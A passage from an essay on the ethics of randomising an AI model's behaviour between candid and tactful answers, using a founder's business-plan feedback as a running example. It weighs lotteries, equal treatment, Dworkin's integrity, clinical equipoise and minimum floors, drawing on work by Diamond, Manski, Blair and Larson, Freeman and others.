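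### Who holds the claims

In the business-plan example, the assistant may owe both candour and tact to the same founder. Diamond's problem arises only when one person loses a good to another. A coin toss between candour and tact can't protect the founder from being passed over for someone else, because nobody else is involved. Which answer she would choose matters more, and the assistant can often ask her.

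A lottery makes more sense if someone else has a stake in the answer. Suppose the founder wants encouragement, but her sister is about to lend the business her own savings and would be better off if the founder heard the truth. The sister never speaks to the assistant, so it is debatable whether the assistant owes her anything. If it does, the two women have competing claims on the same answer. If the sister's claim were four times as strong, a weighted lottery would produce the candid answer 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the sister could lose her savings to spare the founder an unpleasant conversation. Many people would conclude that the assistant should always be candid here, just as the rescuer should always save the five.

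The claims may also belong to groups who disagree about how assistants should behave. If one group wants frankness and another wants kindness, and each cares only about its own conversations, the assistant can give both what they want. The groups conflict if each cares how the assistant treats everybody. Even then, an operator with a million conversations can give each group its preferred behaviour in half of them. The good is therefore divisible, and no lottery is needed because alternating between the behaviours would divide it just as well.

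Some values may not correspond to anyone's claim. A developer might value candour because false beliefs spread, without thinking that anybody in particular is owed a candid answer. In that case, the assistant treats nobody unfairly by being less candid than it could be. The developer can still count the false beliefs as a harm, but that is an argument about totals and averages rather than about fairness.

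### Whether candour is scarce

Even when people do have claims, those claims don't always compete. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) considers cases in which several candidates could receive a good but there isn't enough for all of them. Giving one founder a candid answer, however, leaves just as much candour for the next. If Ben asks why he had to take part in a coin toss, the government can answer that it had only one good to give. An operator can't give this answer to a founder who lost the draw for candour, because the candour she missed didn't go to anyone else.

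Operators can make candid answers scarce by imposing a limit, such as the required average of 6 for tact, which allows them in only half of conversations. A random draw is a fair way to ration them, but the founders who lose the draw can reasonably ask why the limit exists. Protecting the operator's satisfaction ratings would be a poor reason for not warning a founder about a forecast that could ruin her.

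Loans and appointments with human advisers are scarce. A bank with money for 100 loans can't lend to 1,000 applicants. If its scoring model can't reliably separate the applicants near the cut-off, a lottery gives each of them a chance at a loan, though the bank would have to refuse most of them anyway. An assistant that helps to allocate such goods may have a good reason to randomise who gets them, but it has no reason to randomise how honestly it explains the decision.

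A single answer can't be both fully candid and fully tactful. In that sense it is indivisible, and it resembles Diamond's good if different people want different things from it. But the guarded compromise shows that candour can come in degrees. Unlike Diamond's government, the operator could give part of each value in every answer, and it rejects that option only because it prefers the higher averages.

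### A fair lottery over statements

The comparison with Diamond is closer when many people have to share one text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) studies how a language model could write a statement on behalf of a group whose members disagree. It proposes one method that draws the statement from a fair lottery and another that looks for a single statement acceptable to everyone.

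In both methods, a language model prompted with a participant's written opinion stands in for that participant. For the lottery, a statement's utility to a participant is the probability that this model would produce it. Blair and Larson then want a lottery in the *ex ante core*, which means that no group of participants could do better with its proportional share of the probability. A group of $|S|$ people out of $|N|$ can block a lottery $p$ if there is another lottery $p'$ such that

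$$\frac{|S|}{|N|}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p)$$

for everyone in the group, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here $U_i$ is participant $i$'s expected utility.

Suppose two participants want statement A and a third wants statement B, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Always choosing A gives the third participant nothing. She can block it, because her one-third share of the probability could give her 1/3. The two supporters of A can block a fair coin flip, because their share would give each of them 2/3 instead of 1/2. No group can block a lottery that chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so that lottery is in the core.

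Blair and Larson find such a lottery by maximising the product of the participants' expected utilities, known as *Nash welfare*. Geometric rationality uses the same rule for two equally weighted parties. A lottery can be in the core without randomising. If candour and tact had separate claimants and the answer worth (7, 7) existed, the fair lottery would produce that answer every time.

The method lists the possible statements and works out the best probability for each. It then writes a statement one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to its conditional probability given the tokens already written. Suppose the best probabilities are 30% for one statement, 20% for another that starts with the same token, and 50% for a third that starts with a different token. The system chooses the shared first token half the time, and then continues with the first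 statement in 60% of those cases. Blair and Larson prove that this reproduces the original probabilities exactly.

One test of the Nash lottery used a small artificial example with three choices at each of four steps, giving 81 possible statements, and simulated participants whose preferences could be more or less polarised. No group could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of polarisation. Groups could easily block the statement with the highest total utility when preferences were polarised, and a lottery giving every statement the same probability became steadily easier to block as polarisation increased. A theorem already guarantees that the Nash lottery is in the core, so the test mainly shows how badly the alternatives do.

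Longer texts have far too many possible versions to list. Blair and Larson suggest building statements from larger blocks of tokens, which reduces the number of options but guarantees fairness only among those that remain. They prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the excluded statements may be the ones that everybody values. A developer could therefore run a perfectly fair lottery between two poor statements after overlooking a good one.

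For a single statement, Blair and Larson instead try to make the result as good as possible for the participant who likes it least. They search through possible continuations as the model writes, because choosing the safest next token each time can produce vague, noncommittal text. By searching further ahead, they can keep a contentious opening if a suitable qualification follows.

Blair and Larson tried this on three topics using a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is more probable for the model prompted with a given opinion, and recorded the worst (highest) result among the participants. Keeping the four most promising partial statements at each step gave an average of 2.87, looking four tokens ahead gave 4.18, and choosing the best of four complete drafts gave 6.35. They also tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group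 statements and revises them using participants' criticisms. A version using the same small model scored 9.67, and statements from the original scored 15.69, though they note that a different model wrote the original's statements.

These scores favour the search methods somewhat, because the same kind of model guides the search and grades the results. Blair and Larson also checked the model's probabilities against ratings from 42 people who had given their opinions on abortion. The correlation improved when the model was given more of each person's opinion, but it remained fairly low even with the full text, so a statement that scores well for the least satisfied simulated participant might still annoy the real person.

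Blair and Larson did not compare the two methods directly. They tested the lottery only on artificial preferences and the single statement on real topics. They recommend treating the output of either method as a contribution to the group's discussion, not a binding decision. But a group that only wants something to discuss can read several statements, so it doesn't need to draw one by lot.

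## The case against mixing: each interaction must be defensible on its own

A founder who gets the evasive answer can ask why the assistant didn't mention the forecast. If the operator uses a mixture, the true explanation is that the coin came up tails. Opponents of mixing think the operator owes her a better explanation, one that defends the answer she got without pointing to other founders' answers or to her chance of getting a different one.

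### Treating a patient by coin toss

Roijers and colleagues see no reason to rule out random policies in most applications, but they warn that in some cases such policies are "clearly undesirable or even unethical". Their example is a patient whose treatment depends on a coin toss. They don't explain why, but one reason, under ESR, is that a coin toss between two treatments can't be worth more to the patient than the better of the two.

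The same is true for a doctor with thousands of patients. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) describes a doctor who wants the best average health across all patients and knows how likely each outcome is. This doctor should give all patients who look alike on the available information the same treatment, the one with the highest average benefit. Caring about averages is therefore not enough to justify randomising.

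Doctors assign treatments at random in clinical trials, but Manski notes that modern medical ethics allows this only under *clinical equipoise*, when doctors don't yet know which treatment is better. Random assignment makes the trial informative because patients who are otherwise alike receive different treatments.

Manski's own research gives another reason to divide patients between treatments under uncertainty. Suppose one of two treatments is better by 1 unit per patient, but nobody knows which. *Regret* is how far the average result falls short of the best possible. If everyone gets the same treatment, the regret could be 1. If half the patients get each treatment, the regret is 1/2 whichever treatment is better. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will therefore split the patients equally.

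A developer might be in a similar position. Some founders who hear that their forecast is unrealistic will fix it, while others may abandon a business that could have worked. If the developer can't tell which effect is larger, it has a reason to try both answers and compare the results until it can. The half-and-half mixture of candour and tact has a different purpose, since its supporters assume they already know the scores and would keep randomising indefinitely.

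### Same chances, different outcomes

Diamond's example can also be used against people who judge fairness only by chances. Suppose the government can toss a coin for Ann and Ben in two ways. With a *shared* coin, heads gives the good to both and tails to neither. With a *divided* coin, heads gives it to Ann alone and tails to Ben alone.

| Coin | Each person's chance | Expected total | Product of expected utilities | Average product after the toss |
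|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Divided | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

Ann and Ben have the same chances with either coin, so someone who looks only at chances must be indifferent. But they always end up equal with the shared coin and never with the divided one. Someone who cares about ex post fairness therefore has a reason to prefer the shared coin, as the last column shows.

That reason isn't always decisive. If the good is a place in a lifeboat, the shared coin has an even chance of leaving both people to drown, while the divided coin always saves one. Many people would therefore choose the divided coin, even though it guarantees an unequal result.

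An operator could toss a shared coin once a month and give every founder that month the same answer. Each founder would still have an even chance of candour, but the month's average would be either (10, 2) or (2, 10). If the operator had to keep tact at an average of at least 6 every month, it would fail in about half of them.

To get a reliable average of (6, 6), the operator has to toss a coin separately for each founder, so that candid and evasive answers balance out. But these separate tosses also give identical founders different answers, so the operator can't keep that average without the inequality.

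### How much equal treatment matters

Manski calls these two standards *ex ante* and *ex post* equal treatment, and observes that democratic societies usually insist on *ex post*. Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. Courts read the Equal Protection clause of the US Constitution as requiring the same laws for everyone in a jurisdiction, so giving everyone the same chance of falling under a harsher law would not satisfy it.

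The exceptions Manski lists are random tax audits, drug tests and airport searches, calls for jury service, the US green card lottery and the Vietnam War draft lottery. He takes them as evidence that society is somewhat willing to accept equal chances with unequal results.

Most of these exceptions have a justification that doesn't carry over to candid answers. The government issues a limited number of residence permits, and a court needs only a few jurors at a time. Audits and searches work partly because nobody can predict them, and checking everyone would be expensive. Taxpayers also owe the same amount whether or not they are audited. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be to have human reviewers check randomly chosen conversations, which would be much easier to defend than randomly choosing which founders hear about the flaw in their plan.

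The strength of this objection depends on what kind of principle equal treatment is. Manski reports three interpretations from a 1980 textbook by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. If equal treatment matters only because it usually produces the best results, the mixture's higher averages answer the objection. If it is a separate principle of justice to weigh against good results, an operator has to decide whether one extra point of candour and one of tact are worth the inequality. If it limits the means a government may use, no gain in the averages can justify the mixture.

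One way to choose between these views is to imagine what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position. Manski contrasts two versions of this thought experiment. Harsanyi supposed that people would assume they were equally likely to end up in any position, and would choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. John Rawls thought they would choose the one that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Manski notes that Harsanyi's version guarantees equal treatment ex ante but allows extreme inequality afterwards, while Rawls's version protects the worst off but ignores how everyone above them fares.

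Suppose founders choose an assistant this way, and all think an answer is only as good as its weaker side. The mixture is then worth 2 to every founder, whichever answer she draws, and the guarded compromise is worth 5, so Harsanyi and Rawls would both choose the compromise.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagree if founders value the candid answer at 9, the evasive answer at 4 and the compromise at 6. An even mixture of the candid and evasive answers has an expected utility of 6.5, so Harsanyi ranks it above the compromise, whereas Rawls ranks it below because some founders end up with 4. But neither would choose the mixture if the operator could be candid with everyone, which gives every founder 9. Even Harsanyi's version, which is more tolerant of unequal results, gives no reason to randomise, because a mixture never has a higher expected utility than the best of its parts.

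Giving everyone the same answer doesn't make the results equal. In Manski's medical example, a treatment works better for some groups than for others. If doctors treat every group at the same rate, health outcomes will differ, and to equalise them doctors would have to treat the groups at different rates. Similarly, an experienced founder may recognise "may deserve a second look" as a serious warning, while a first-time founder takes it as a formality. An operator who wants both to understand the risk should adapt the wording to each of them, since choosing it at random would do nothing to help the first-time founder.

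### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a well-known argument against splitting the difference between principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he considers what he calls *checkerboard* laws, which settle a moral disagreement by applying each side's principle to some of the people affected. As Crowe recounts in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*, Dworkin asks why a parliament divided over abortion shouldn't make it a crime for women born in even years and allow it for women born in odd years. He also gives the example of a law that bans racial discrimination on buses but permits it in restaurants.

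Dworkin thinks such laws are wrong, but he finds it surprisingly hard to explain why. Westmoreland (1991) sets out the problem in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*. The abortion law is fair in one sense, because it reflects how evenly opinion is divided and gives each side an equal share of control. Each side also expects the checkerboard law to produce fewer injustices than a complete victory for its opponents would. Only a group that can count on winning nearly every vote has a reason of justice to refuse all such compromises in advance.

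Dworkin does not blame the legislators either, because a legislator who votes for the compromise may be trying to get as much as possible of what she thinks right. He adds that people would still object if a computer drew up the law from opinion polls and no legislator had to vote for it.

Dworkin argues that the law lacks *integrity*, the political virtue of acting on a single coherent set of principles. To justify punishing a woman born in an even year, the state must rely on a principle that it has to reject to justify not punishing a woman born in an odd year. He considers this inconsistency wrong in itself, apart from any injustice to the women.

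The mixture of candid and evasive answers looks like a checkerboard policy. The evasive answer is wrong if founders are entitled to hear about serious flaws, and the candid answer is wrong if sparing their feelings matters more. It's hard to see how any one view of what founders are owed could justify both.

Defenders of mixing can reply that one principle does cover both answers: an assistant should achieve the best possible averages for candour and tact. Westmoreland's criticism of Dworkin supports this reply. He points out that a state whose single principle is to minimise the total number of injustices could pass the abortion law consistently, because it would be applying the same principle to every woman, and so the law would satisfy integrity.

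Caring about both candour and tact is also coherent. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, distinguishes a conflict between principles from a contradiction. Liberals value both freedom and equality, which often conflict, but this doesn't make liberalism incoherent. Marmor also argues that a liberal state shouldn't aim for complete moral coherence, because its citizens reasonably hold moral views that contradict each other.

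### Other explanations of what is wrong

If checkerboard laws can satisfy integrity, something else must explain why people object to them, and Westmoreland argues that it is justice. He denies that justice means keeping the total number of injustices low, because a state with that aim would sometimes have to convict an innocent person to prevent a larger number of wrongs. He reads Dworkin's own theory of rights as giving each person a claim to equal concern that the state can't trade away for better treatment of others.

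This explanation applies to the mixture even though the charge of incoherence doesn't. The operator withholds a warning from one founder to improve the averages across all founders. If she has a right to the warning, giving others candid answers doesn't make up for withholding it from her. The stakes are far lower than in a criminal trial, and somebody who accepts Westmoreland's point about convicting the innocent may still doubt that founders have any such right.

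Marmor has a simpler explanation, that checkerboard laws draw a distinction without a good reason. He accepts an arbitrary line when there is a good reason to have a line somewhere. For instance, a country has to set some birth date as the cut-off for voting in the next election, even though no particular date is special. But he sees no reason to have an arbitrary cut-off for abortion.

By this test, the mixture is easier to defend than the abortion law, because it gains one extra point on each value. But a country that lets adults vote and keeps young children from voting has to draw a line somewhere, whereas the operator could avoid one by giving every founder the guarded answer. So the mixture passes Marmor's test only if the extra points are a good enough reason to divide founders when a uniform answer is available. They probably aren't if a uniform answer would only make the feedback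 slightly blander. They might be if the guarded answer were so vague that it helped nobody.

Crowe also doubts that integrity is valuable for its own sake. He gives the example of someone writing a policy statement for a political party. The writer has to make the statement consistent with the party's published platform if the party wants it to follow from that platform, but consistency doesn't serve the leaders' purpose if they only want something politically useful. Similarly, he argues, people object to checkerboard laws because they see the legal system as serving certain basic principles, which arbitrary compromises fail to respect.

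For an assistant, this makes the operator's public commitments important. If an operator advertises an assistant that points out serious risks, every evasive answer about the forecast breaks that commitment, whether or not the assistant chose it at random. An operator that openly offers "frank feedback half the time" makes no such commitment, although few customers might want that.

On all of these explanations, the difference between two founders' answers is at most part of the problem. An operator could remove it by giving every founder the evasive answer, but then none of them would hear about the flaw. If the evasive answer wrongs a founder, it does so whether or not another founder gets a better one. The inequality is a separate complaint, and it matters most when each answer would be acceptable if every founder received it.

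### Whether the argument applies to a private assistant

Dworkin was writing about states, and his argument relies on features of states that most assistants lack. Crowe notes that Dworkin claims integrity as a distinct value only within political communities with an Anglo-American common law system. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, reconstructs the argument as a long series of conditions. A state can legitimately use force only if its citizens have an obligation to obey. They have that obligation only if they form a genuine community, and they form one only if they treat the principles behind past decisions as binding in new cases. Waldron finds the argument interesting but full of gaps.

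An assistant that comments on a business plan doesn't force anyone to do anything, so the first step of the chain doesn't apply. The founder can ignore the answer, ask a friend or use a different assistant. Differences between companies' assistants are even less of a problem, because nobody has adopted a checkerboard policy if one company sells a blunt assistant and another sells a gentle one. Waldron cites a 1989 essay in which Dworkin says that a society doesn't need integrity in its overall ethical character, because the many separate choices that shape it are not acts of government.

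The argument applies much more directly when a public body runs the assistant. Suppose a tax office's assistant warns half of callers that they will be penalised for filing late and only reassures the other half. The office then fines everyone who files late. It would be using force against people after giving them different information for no reason connected with them.

Private organisations can have a similar kind of power. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin discusses parents who are deciding whether to make a child keep a promise to a sibling. As Waldron describes the example, the parents have to ask whether it matters how they used their authority on similar occasions, or how one parent used it when the other was away. If past decisions can bind parents in this way, they can plausibly bind an employer whose assistant screens job applications or a lender whose assistant decides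 on loans, because the constraint comes from the authority behind the decision.

Dworkin's argument can also be extended to a private assistant through the personal ideal on which he modelled political integrity. We admire people who live by their convictions, even when we disagree with them, and think less of people who act on a whim. A human adviser who tossed a coin to decide whether to mention a serious flaw would fall short of this ideal, even if her advice were excellent on average. Her clients couldn't tell from her silence whether she thought the plan was sound.

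Waldron warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, because he believes the reasons for personal integrity are quite different from Dworkin's reasons for political integrity. It is also unclear who would hold the convictions when an assistant gives the answers. The operator is the safer candidate, because it chose the policy and can explain it. If it sincerely believes in maximising the averages and says so, its policy isn't whimsical, even though each answer depends on chance. The personal ideal therefore counts more against an operator that hides the randomisation than against one that discloses it.

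### Standards for every conversation

A developer can avoid much of this debate by adopting a rule that applies to each conversation. The rule's wording then determines whether the mixture is allowed. If the rule forbids only false statements, the evasive answer passes as long as the research and layout it praises are good. If the rule also forbids leaving users with a false impression, the evasive answer probably fails, because a founder who asked for a judgement will take silence about the forecast as approval. If the rule requires the assistant to volunteer serious problems, the evasive answer clearly fails.

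Under either of the stricter rules, the probability of an evasive answer doesn't affect whether it is permissible. Cutting that probability from one half to one in ten would reduce the number of violations, but each evasive answer would still be a violation. Similarly, an accountant who hides losses from one client in ten can't justify doing so by being honest with the others.

Some people think this ignores the scale at which assistants work. Many users send much the same request, so the assistant's way of answering it is in effect a policy for all of them. It is sensible to choose an answer by considering everyone who might receive it, but this doesn't favour mixing unless there is a limit on the averages. Suppose 1,000 founders send the flawed plan. 700 have not yet borrowed money, and the candid answer would benefit each of them by 3 units compared with the evasive one. The other 300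 have already signed a loan they can't cancel, and the candid answer would harm each of them by 2 units by causing distress. Being candid with everyone produces a net gain of 1,500 units, while tossing a coin to choose between the two answers produces 750 on average.

The operator gains more by giving everyone the better answer, and even more by asking founders whether they have signed. If it could then be candid with the 700 and gentle with the 300, it would gain 2,100 units.

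### Engineering with and without randomness

Ruling out random policies makes the design problem harder. Roijers and colleagues consider a designer who has to prepare a set of policies before learning exactly how the user values the objectives. If mixing is allowed, the designer needs only the policies that rank first under some weighted sum of the objectives. If only deterministic policies are allowed and the user's utility may be non-linear, the designer needs enough policies to cover the whole Pareto front. For the business plan, that means finding the guarded compromise as well as the candid and evasive answers. In larger problems, the front can contain a huge number of policies whose values barely differ.

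Deterministic policies can also be awkward to represent. In White's example, the best non-random policy may alternate between two actions even though the situation never changes. Standard methods estimate the value of each action in each situation and choose the highest-valued one, so they would pick the same action every time. To alternate, the system must track the time step or what it has already collected.

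A deterministic system is easier to test. If it mishandles a request, one run will show it. If a random system mishandles the request 5% of the time, a tester who runs it 20 times has only a 64% chance of seeing the failure, and needs 59 runs for a 95% chance. This is a serious problem when a system has learned its own probabilities and nobody knows which behaviours it might produce, but less serious when a developer deliberately mixes two known behaviours and can test each one separately.

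Complaints are also easier to investigate when the system is deterministic. If a founder says that the assistant never mentioned the forecast, an engineer can check by rerunning her request. If the system randomises, the rerun may mention the forecast even if the original answer didn't, so the engineer will need a record of the original draw to know what happened.

A developer could solve this problem by replacing the coin with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The assistant could hash the founder's account number and give the candid answer if the result is odd and the evasive answer if it is even. The averages would stay close to (6, 6), engineers could reproduce every answer, and the founder couldn't get a new draw by submitting her plan again. The policy would technically be deterministic, but two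 founders with identical plans could still get different answers because of their account numbers, which have nothing to do with their businesses, much as Dworkin's law treats women differently because of the year they were born.

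## The middle view: randomise only among acceptable behaviours

Many complaints about the coin toss are really about the candid and evasive answers themselves. Someone who shares these complaints can still accept a random choice between two decent answers.

### The rule and an example

Under this view, the developer first discards every behaviour that falls below the floor on any value, and may then choose at random among the rest. The floor applies to each behaviour rather than to the average across behaviours.

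With a floor of 4, only the guarded compromise remains of the original three answers, so there is nothing to randomise. Suppose writers find two more answers. A *direct* answer, scoring (7, 4), calls the renewal figures too optimistic and shows what the business would lose at a more normal rate. A *gentle* answer, scoring (4, 7), praises the plan and lists a lower renewal rate among several things the founder might try.

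An equal mixture of the direct and gentle answers averages (5.5, 5.5), half a point more on each value than the compromise. But people who rate an answer by the lower of its two values give the mixture 4 and the compromise 5 if they rate each conversation separately (ESR). If they rate the averages instead (SER), the mixture gets 5.5 and the compromise still gets 5.

The floor makes the dispute less consequential but doesn't end it. Under ESR, the mixture now scores 1 point below the compromise instead of 3. Two founders with identical plans can get responses that differ by 3 points on candour instead of 8. The gain from mixing also falls, from one point on each value to half a point.

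The example assumes that every direct answer scores exactly 4 for tact. A language model's answers vary, and if they only average 4, some will fall below the floor. A developer would need behaviours that normally score well above the floor, or a check on each answer before the user sees it.

### Treatments that experts disagree about

Medical researchers already follow a rule like this when they assign patients to treatments at random. The legal scholar Charles Fried argued in 1974 that a doctor may do so only if she is personally undecided about which treatment is better. The bioethicist Freedman objected in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that a hunch or a few early results could make the doctor favour one treatment, so under Fried's rule researchers could hardly ever start a trial, let alone finish one.

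Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires only that the expert community has no consensus. A researcher may strongly prefer one treatment, and even want it for her own family, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other. She must also design the trial so that a successful result would settle the disagreement.

*Equipoise* (London, 2020) applies this test to each patient. A treatment is *admissible* for a patient if experts disagree or are uncertain about whether some other option is better for that patient. If every treatment in the trial is admissible, each patient gets something that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend. Equipoise therefore rules out giving some patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists, as *Duty and healing* explains.

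Chance would affect these patients' care even if the trial were forbidden. London points out that when experts disagree, a patient's treatment already depends on where she lives or which doctor is on call. Similarly, if half of human advisers would give the direct answer and half the gentle one, the answer a founder gets depends on which adviser she happens to see.

The probabilities don't have to be equal. In some trials, researchers start with equal chances and assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. Critics object that once one treatment is ahead, doctors shouldn't give anyone the others. London replies that the probabilities can represent the share of experts who favour each treatment, as if the researchers picked an expert at random and followed her advice. As long as informed experts still disagree, every patient gets a treatment that some of those experts would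 choose.

Equipoise applies less clearly to a conflict between values. Freedman denies that a patient's values can restore equipoise when the doctor thinks one treatment is worse for that patient. He thinks offering the worse treatment is bad medicine even if the patient would consent. But he also notes that doctors usually compare treatments on several criteria, such as effectiveness and side effects. Experts may therefore disagree partly about how to weigh these criteria, much as business advisers disagree about bluntness.

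Even then, equipoise gives little support for permanently mixing the direct and gentle answers, because Freedman expects the trial to end the disagreement.

### Fair chances with nearly fair outcomes

A result about dividing goods shows that people can sometimes have equal chances without very unequal outcomes. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) study goods that can't be split, and assume that each person's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. A division is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's bundle more than her own. It is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if removing some single good from the envied bundle would eliminate any envy.

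"Best of Both Worlds: Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Fairness in Resource Allocation" proves that there is always a lottery for dividing indivisible goods that is exactly envy-free ex ante and whose every possible outcome is envy-free up to one good (EF1). Envy-free ex ante means that, before the draw, nobody prefers another person's chances to their own. EF1 means that any envy after the draw would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share. Giving everything to one person at random is also envy-free ex ante, but it leaves everyone else with nothing.

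Their method works in rounds. Everybody "eats" their favourite remaining good at the same speed, moving on to the next favourite when one runs out, until each person has eaten the equivalent of one good. The fraction of a good that a person has eaten becomes their chance of getting it in a draw that gives each person one whole good. The next round does the same with the goods that are left.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a loan, a mentor, an office and a software licence. Ann values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Ben gives the loan and the licence the same values as Ann, but values the office at 3 and the mentor at 2. In the first round, each claims half the loan, then Ann claims half the mentor and Ben half the office. A coin toss then gives either Ann the loan and Ben the office, or Ben the loan and Ann the mentor. Both rank the remaining two goods the same way, so another coin toss decides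 who gets the better one. The four outcomes are equally likely.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, licence | Office, mentor | 5 | 5 |
| Loan, mentor | Office, licence | 7 | 4 |
| Mentor, licence | Loan, office | 4 | 7 |
| Mentor, office | Loan, licence | 5 | 5 |

Each expects 5.25 out of a total of 10, so neither envies the other ex ante. In the second row, Ben values Ann's bundle at 6 and his own at 4, but without the loan hers would be worth only 2 to him. This works in general because each person values the good they get in one round at least as much as anything left for the next. Ben values his first good at least as much as Ann's second, his second at least as much as her third, and so on, so removing Ann's first good ends any envy he has.

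A stricter standard for outcomes can leave nothing to randomise. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two goods, which one person values at 1 and 2 and the other at 1 and 3. They require EF1 and that no other division, even one that splits a good, would benefit someone without hurting anyone else. Only one outcome passes, and it gives the first person the good worth 1 to her, less than half of her total of 3. Later researchers have found stronger guarantees for narrower cases. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) reports one by Bu and colleagues for people who put only two different values on goods.

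The theorem is of little use when an assistant gives each founder a single answer. If Ben envies Ann's answer, removing it leaves him nothing to envy, so every outcome is EF1, including one where Ann gets the candid answer and Ben gets the evasive one. A useful floor for single answers has to be based on the answers themselves.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a lottery

The prospect of a lottery can also help people find a compromise, even if nobody ever holds the lottery. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes that someone unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats therefore can't ignore the rest. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which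 Bostrom says avoids the drawbacks of randomising.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord develop the idea and keep this feature, partly because a real lottery could select an option that almost everyone rejects. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to the view that eating pork is always wrong.

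If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and those who dread the pork or the clams have a reason to bargain for it.

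The business-plan example shows when this kind of bargaining fails. Suppose 50 delegates represent candour and 50 represent tact. They can choose among the three original answers, and each cares only about the expected score on the value they represent. If each side votes for its favourite, both expect 6 from the lottery. The guarded compromise would give each side only 5, so they reject it and the vote is a tie. They would accept an answer that scored 7 on both values.

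Any answer that both sides prefer to the lottery must lie above the straight line between their favourites. Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could recommend a compromise below the line, but these delegates would do so only if they disliked losing more. If each side rated the other's favourite at −4 instead of 2, for example, the lottery would be worth 3 to each, and both would accept the compromise.

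The parliament's choices can also be inconsistent. With three equally probable theories, two-thirds of the delegates can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. The parliament's choice then depends on which options it considers together, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect.

People who are unsure about morality can sometimes split their resources instead of using a vote or a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who divide their money among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to how likely they think each theory is to be true. Money is easy to split this way, but a founder gets only one answer.

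### When chance protects the person answering

Sometimes randomness is valuable in itself. People may lie or refuse to answer if a survey asks whether they have cheated on their taxes. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed using chance to protect their privacy. Each respondent spins a pointer that lands on either "cheated" or "did not cheat", without showing the interviewer the result. She says only whether it landed on the statement that is true of her. The interviewer can't tell from a "yes" or "no" whether she cheated, but can still estimate how many people did.

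Let $s$ be the share of respondents who cheated and $q$ the probability that the pointer lands on "cheated". Cheats say "yes" with probability $q$ and everyone else does so with probability $1-q$, so the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$y = qs + (1-q)(1-s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{y-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

The formula works unless $q$ is 1/2, in which case cheats and non-cheats are equally likely to say "yes" and the answers reveal nothing. In an example from Indiana Public Media, about a quarter of respondents would say "yes" if everyone had cheated and about three-quarters if nobody had, so $q$ is 1/4. If 650 of 1,000 respondents say "yes", the estimate is

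$$s = \frac{0.65-0.75}{-0.5} = 0.2.$$

The 200 cheats would give about 50 "yes" answers and the other 800 people about 600, for a total of 650. Of the 350 people who say "no", about 150 are cheats. A "no" raises the chance that the person who gave it cheated from 20% to 43%, which is far from proof. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 1,000 respondents, its typical error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the direct question.

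The earlier argument that randomising never helps under ESR doesn't apply here, because it relies on a behaviour having the same score whether or not the system mixes it with others. A "no" protects a respondent only because others might say it by chance, and it would expose her if only cheats said it. No fixed rule could keep her secret and still let the researcher learn anything about the group.

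The pointer protects every respondent wherever it lands, so the survey can meet a minimum standard of privacy in every interview, as long as the interviewer can't keep repeating the question. Tossing a coin to choose between candid and evasive answers doesn't give founders a similar benefit, because a founder who gets the evasive answer is no better off for having had a chance of the candid one.

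### Who sets the floor, and where

One objection to the middle view is that choosing the floor settles all the moral questions. In the business-plan example, that choice largely determines whether there is more than one acceptable behaviour to randomise between.

| Floor on both values | Answers that pass | Best equal averages | ESR of that policy, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All five | (6, 6) | 2 |
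| 4 | Direct, gentle, guarded | (5.5, 5.5) | 4 |
| 5 | Guarded | (5, 5) | 5 |
| 6 | None | None | None |

If the floor is set at 2, the original coin toss is acceptable again. At 5, everyone gets the guarded compromise, and at 6 the assistant has no acceptable response. People who disagreed about randomising could have the same disagreement about where to set the floor.

That objection is largely right, but the new argument is easier to have. People can ask what a founder needs to know before borrowing money, and look for evidence, instead of debating lotteries in general. A floor of 4 on both values also guarantees that nobody gets an answer scoring less than 4 on either, whatever the probabilities. The choice between the lottery and the compromise still matters, though, because a founder who would have got 5 for candour from the compromise might get 4 from the lottery. An operator who can't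 explain why the lottery's higher averages are worth that risk should use the compromise.

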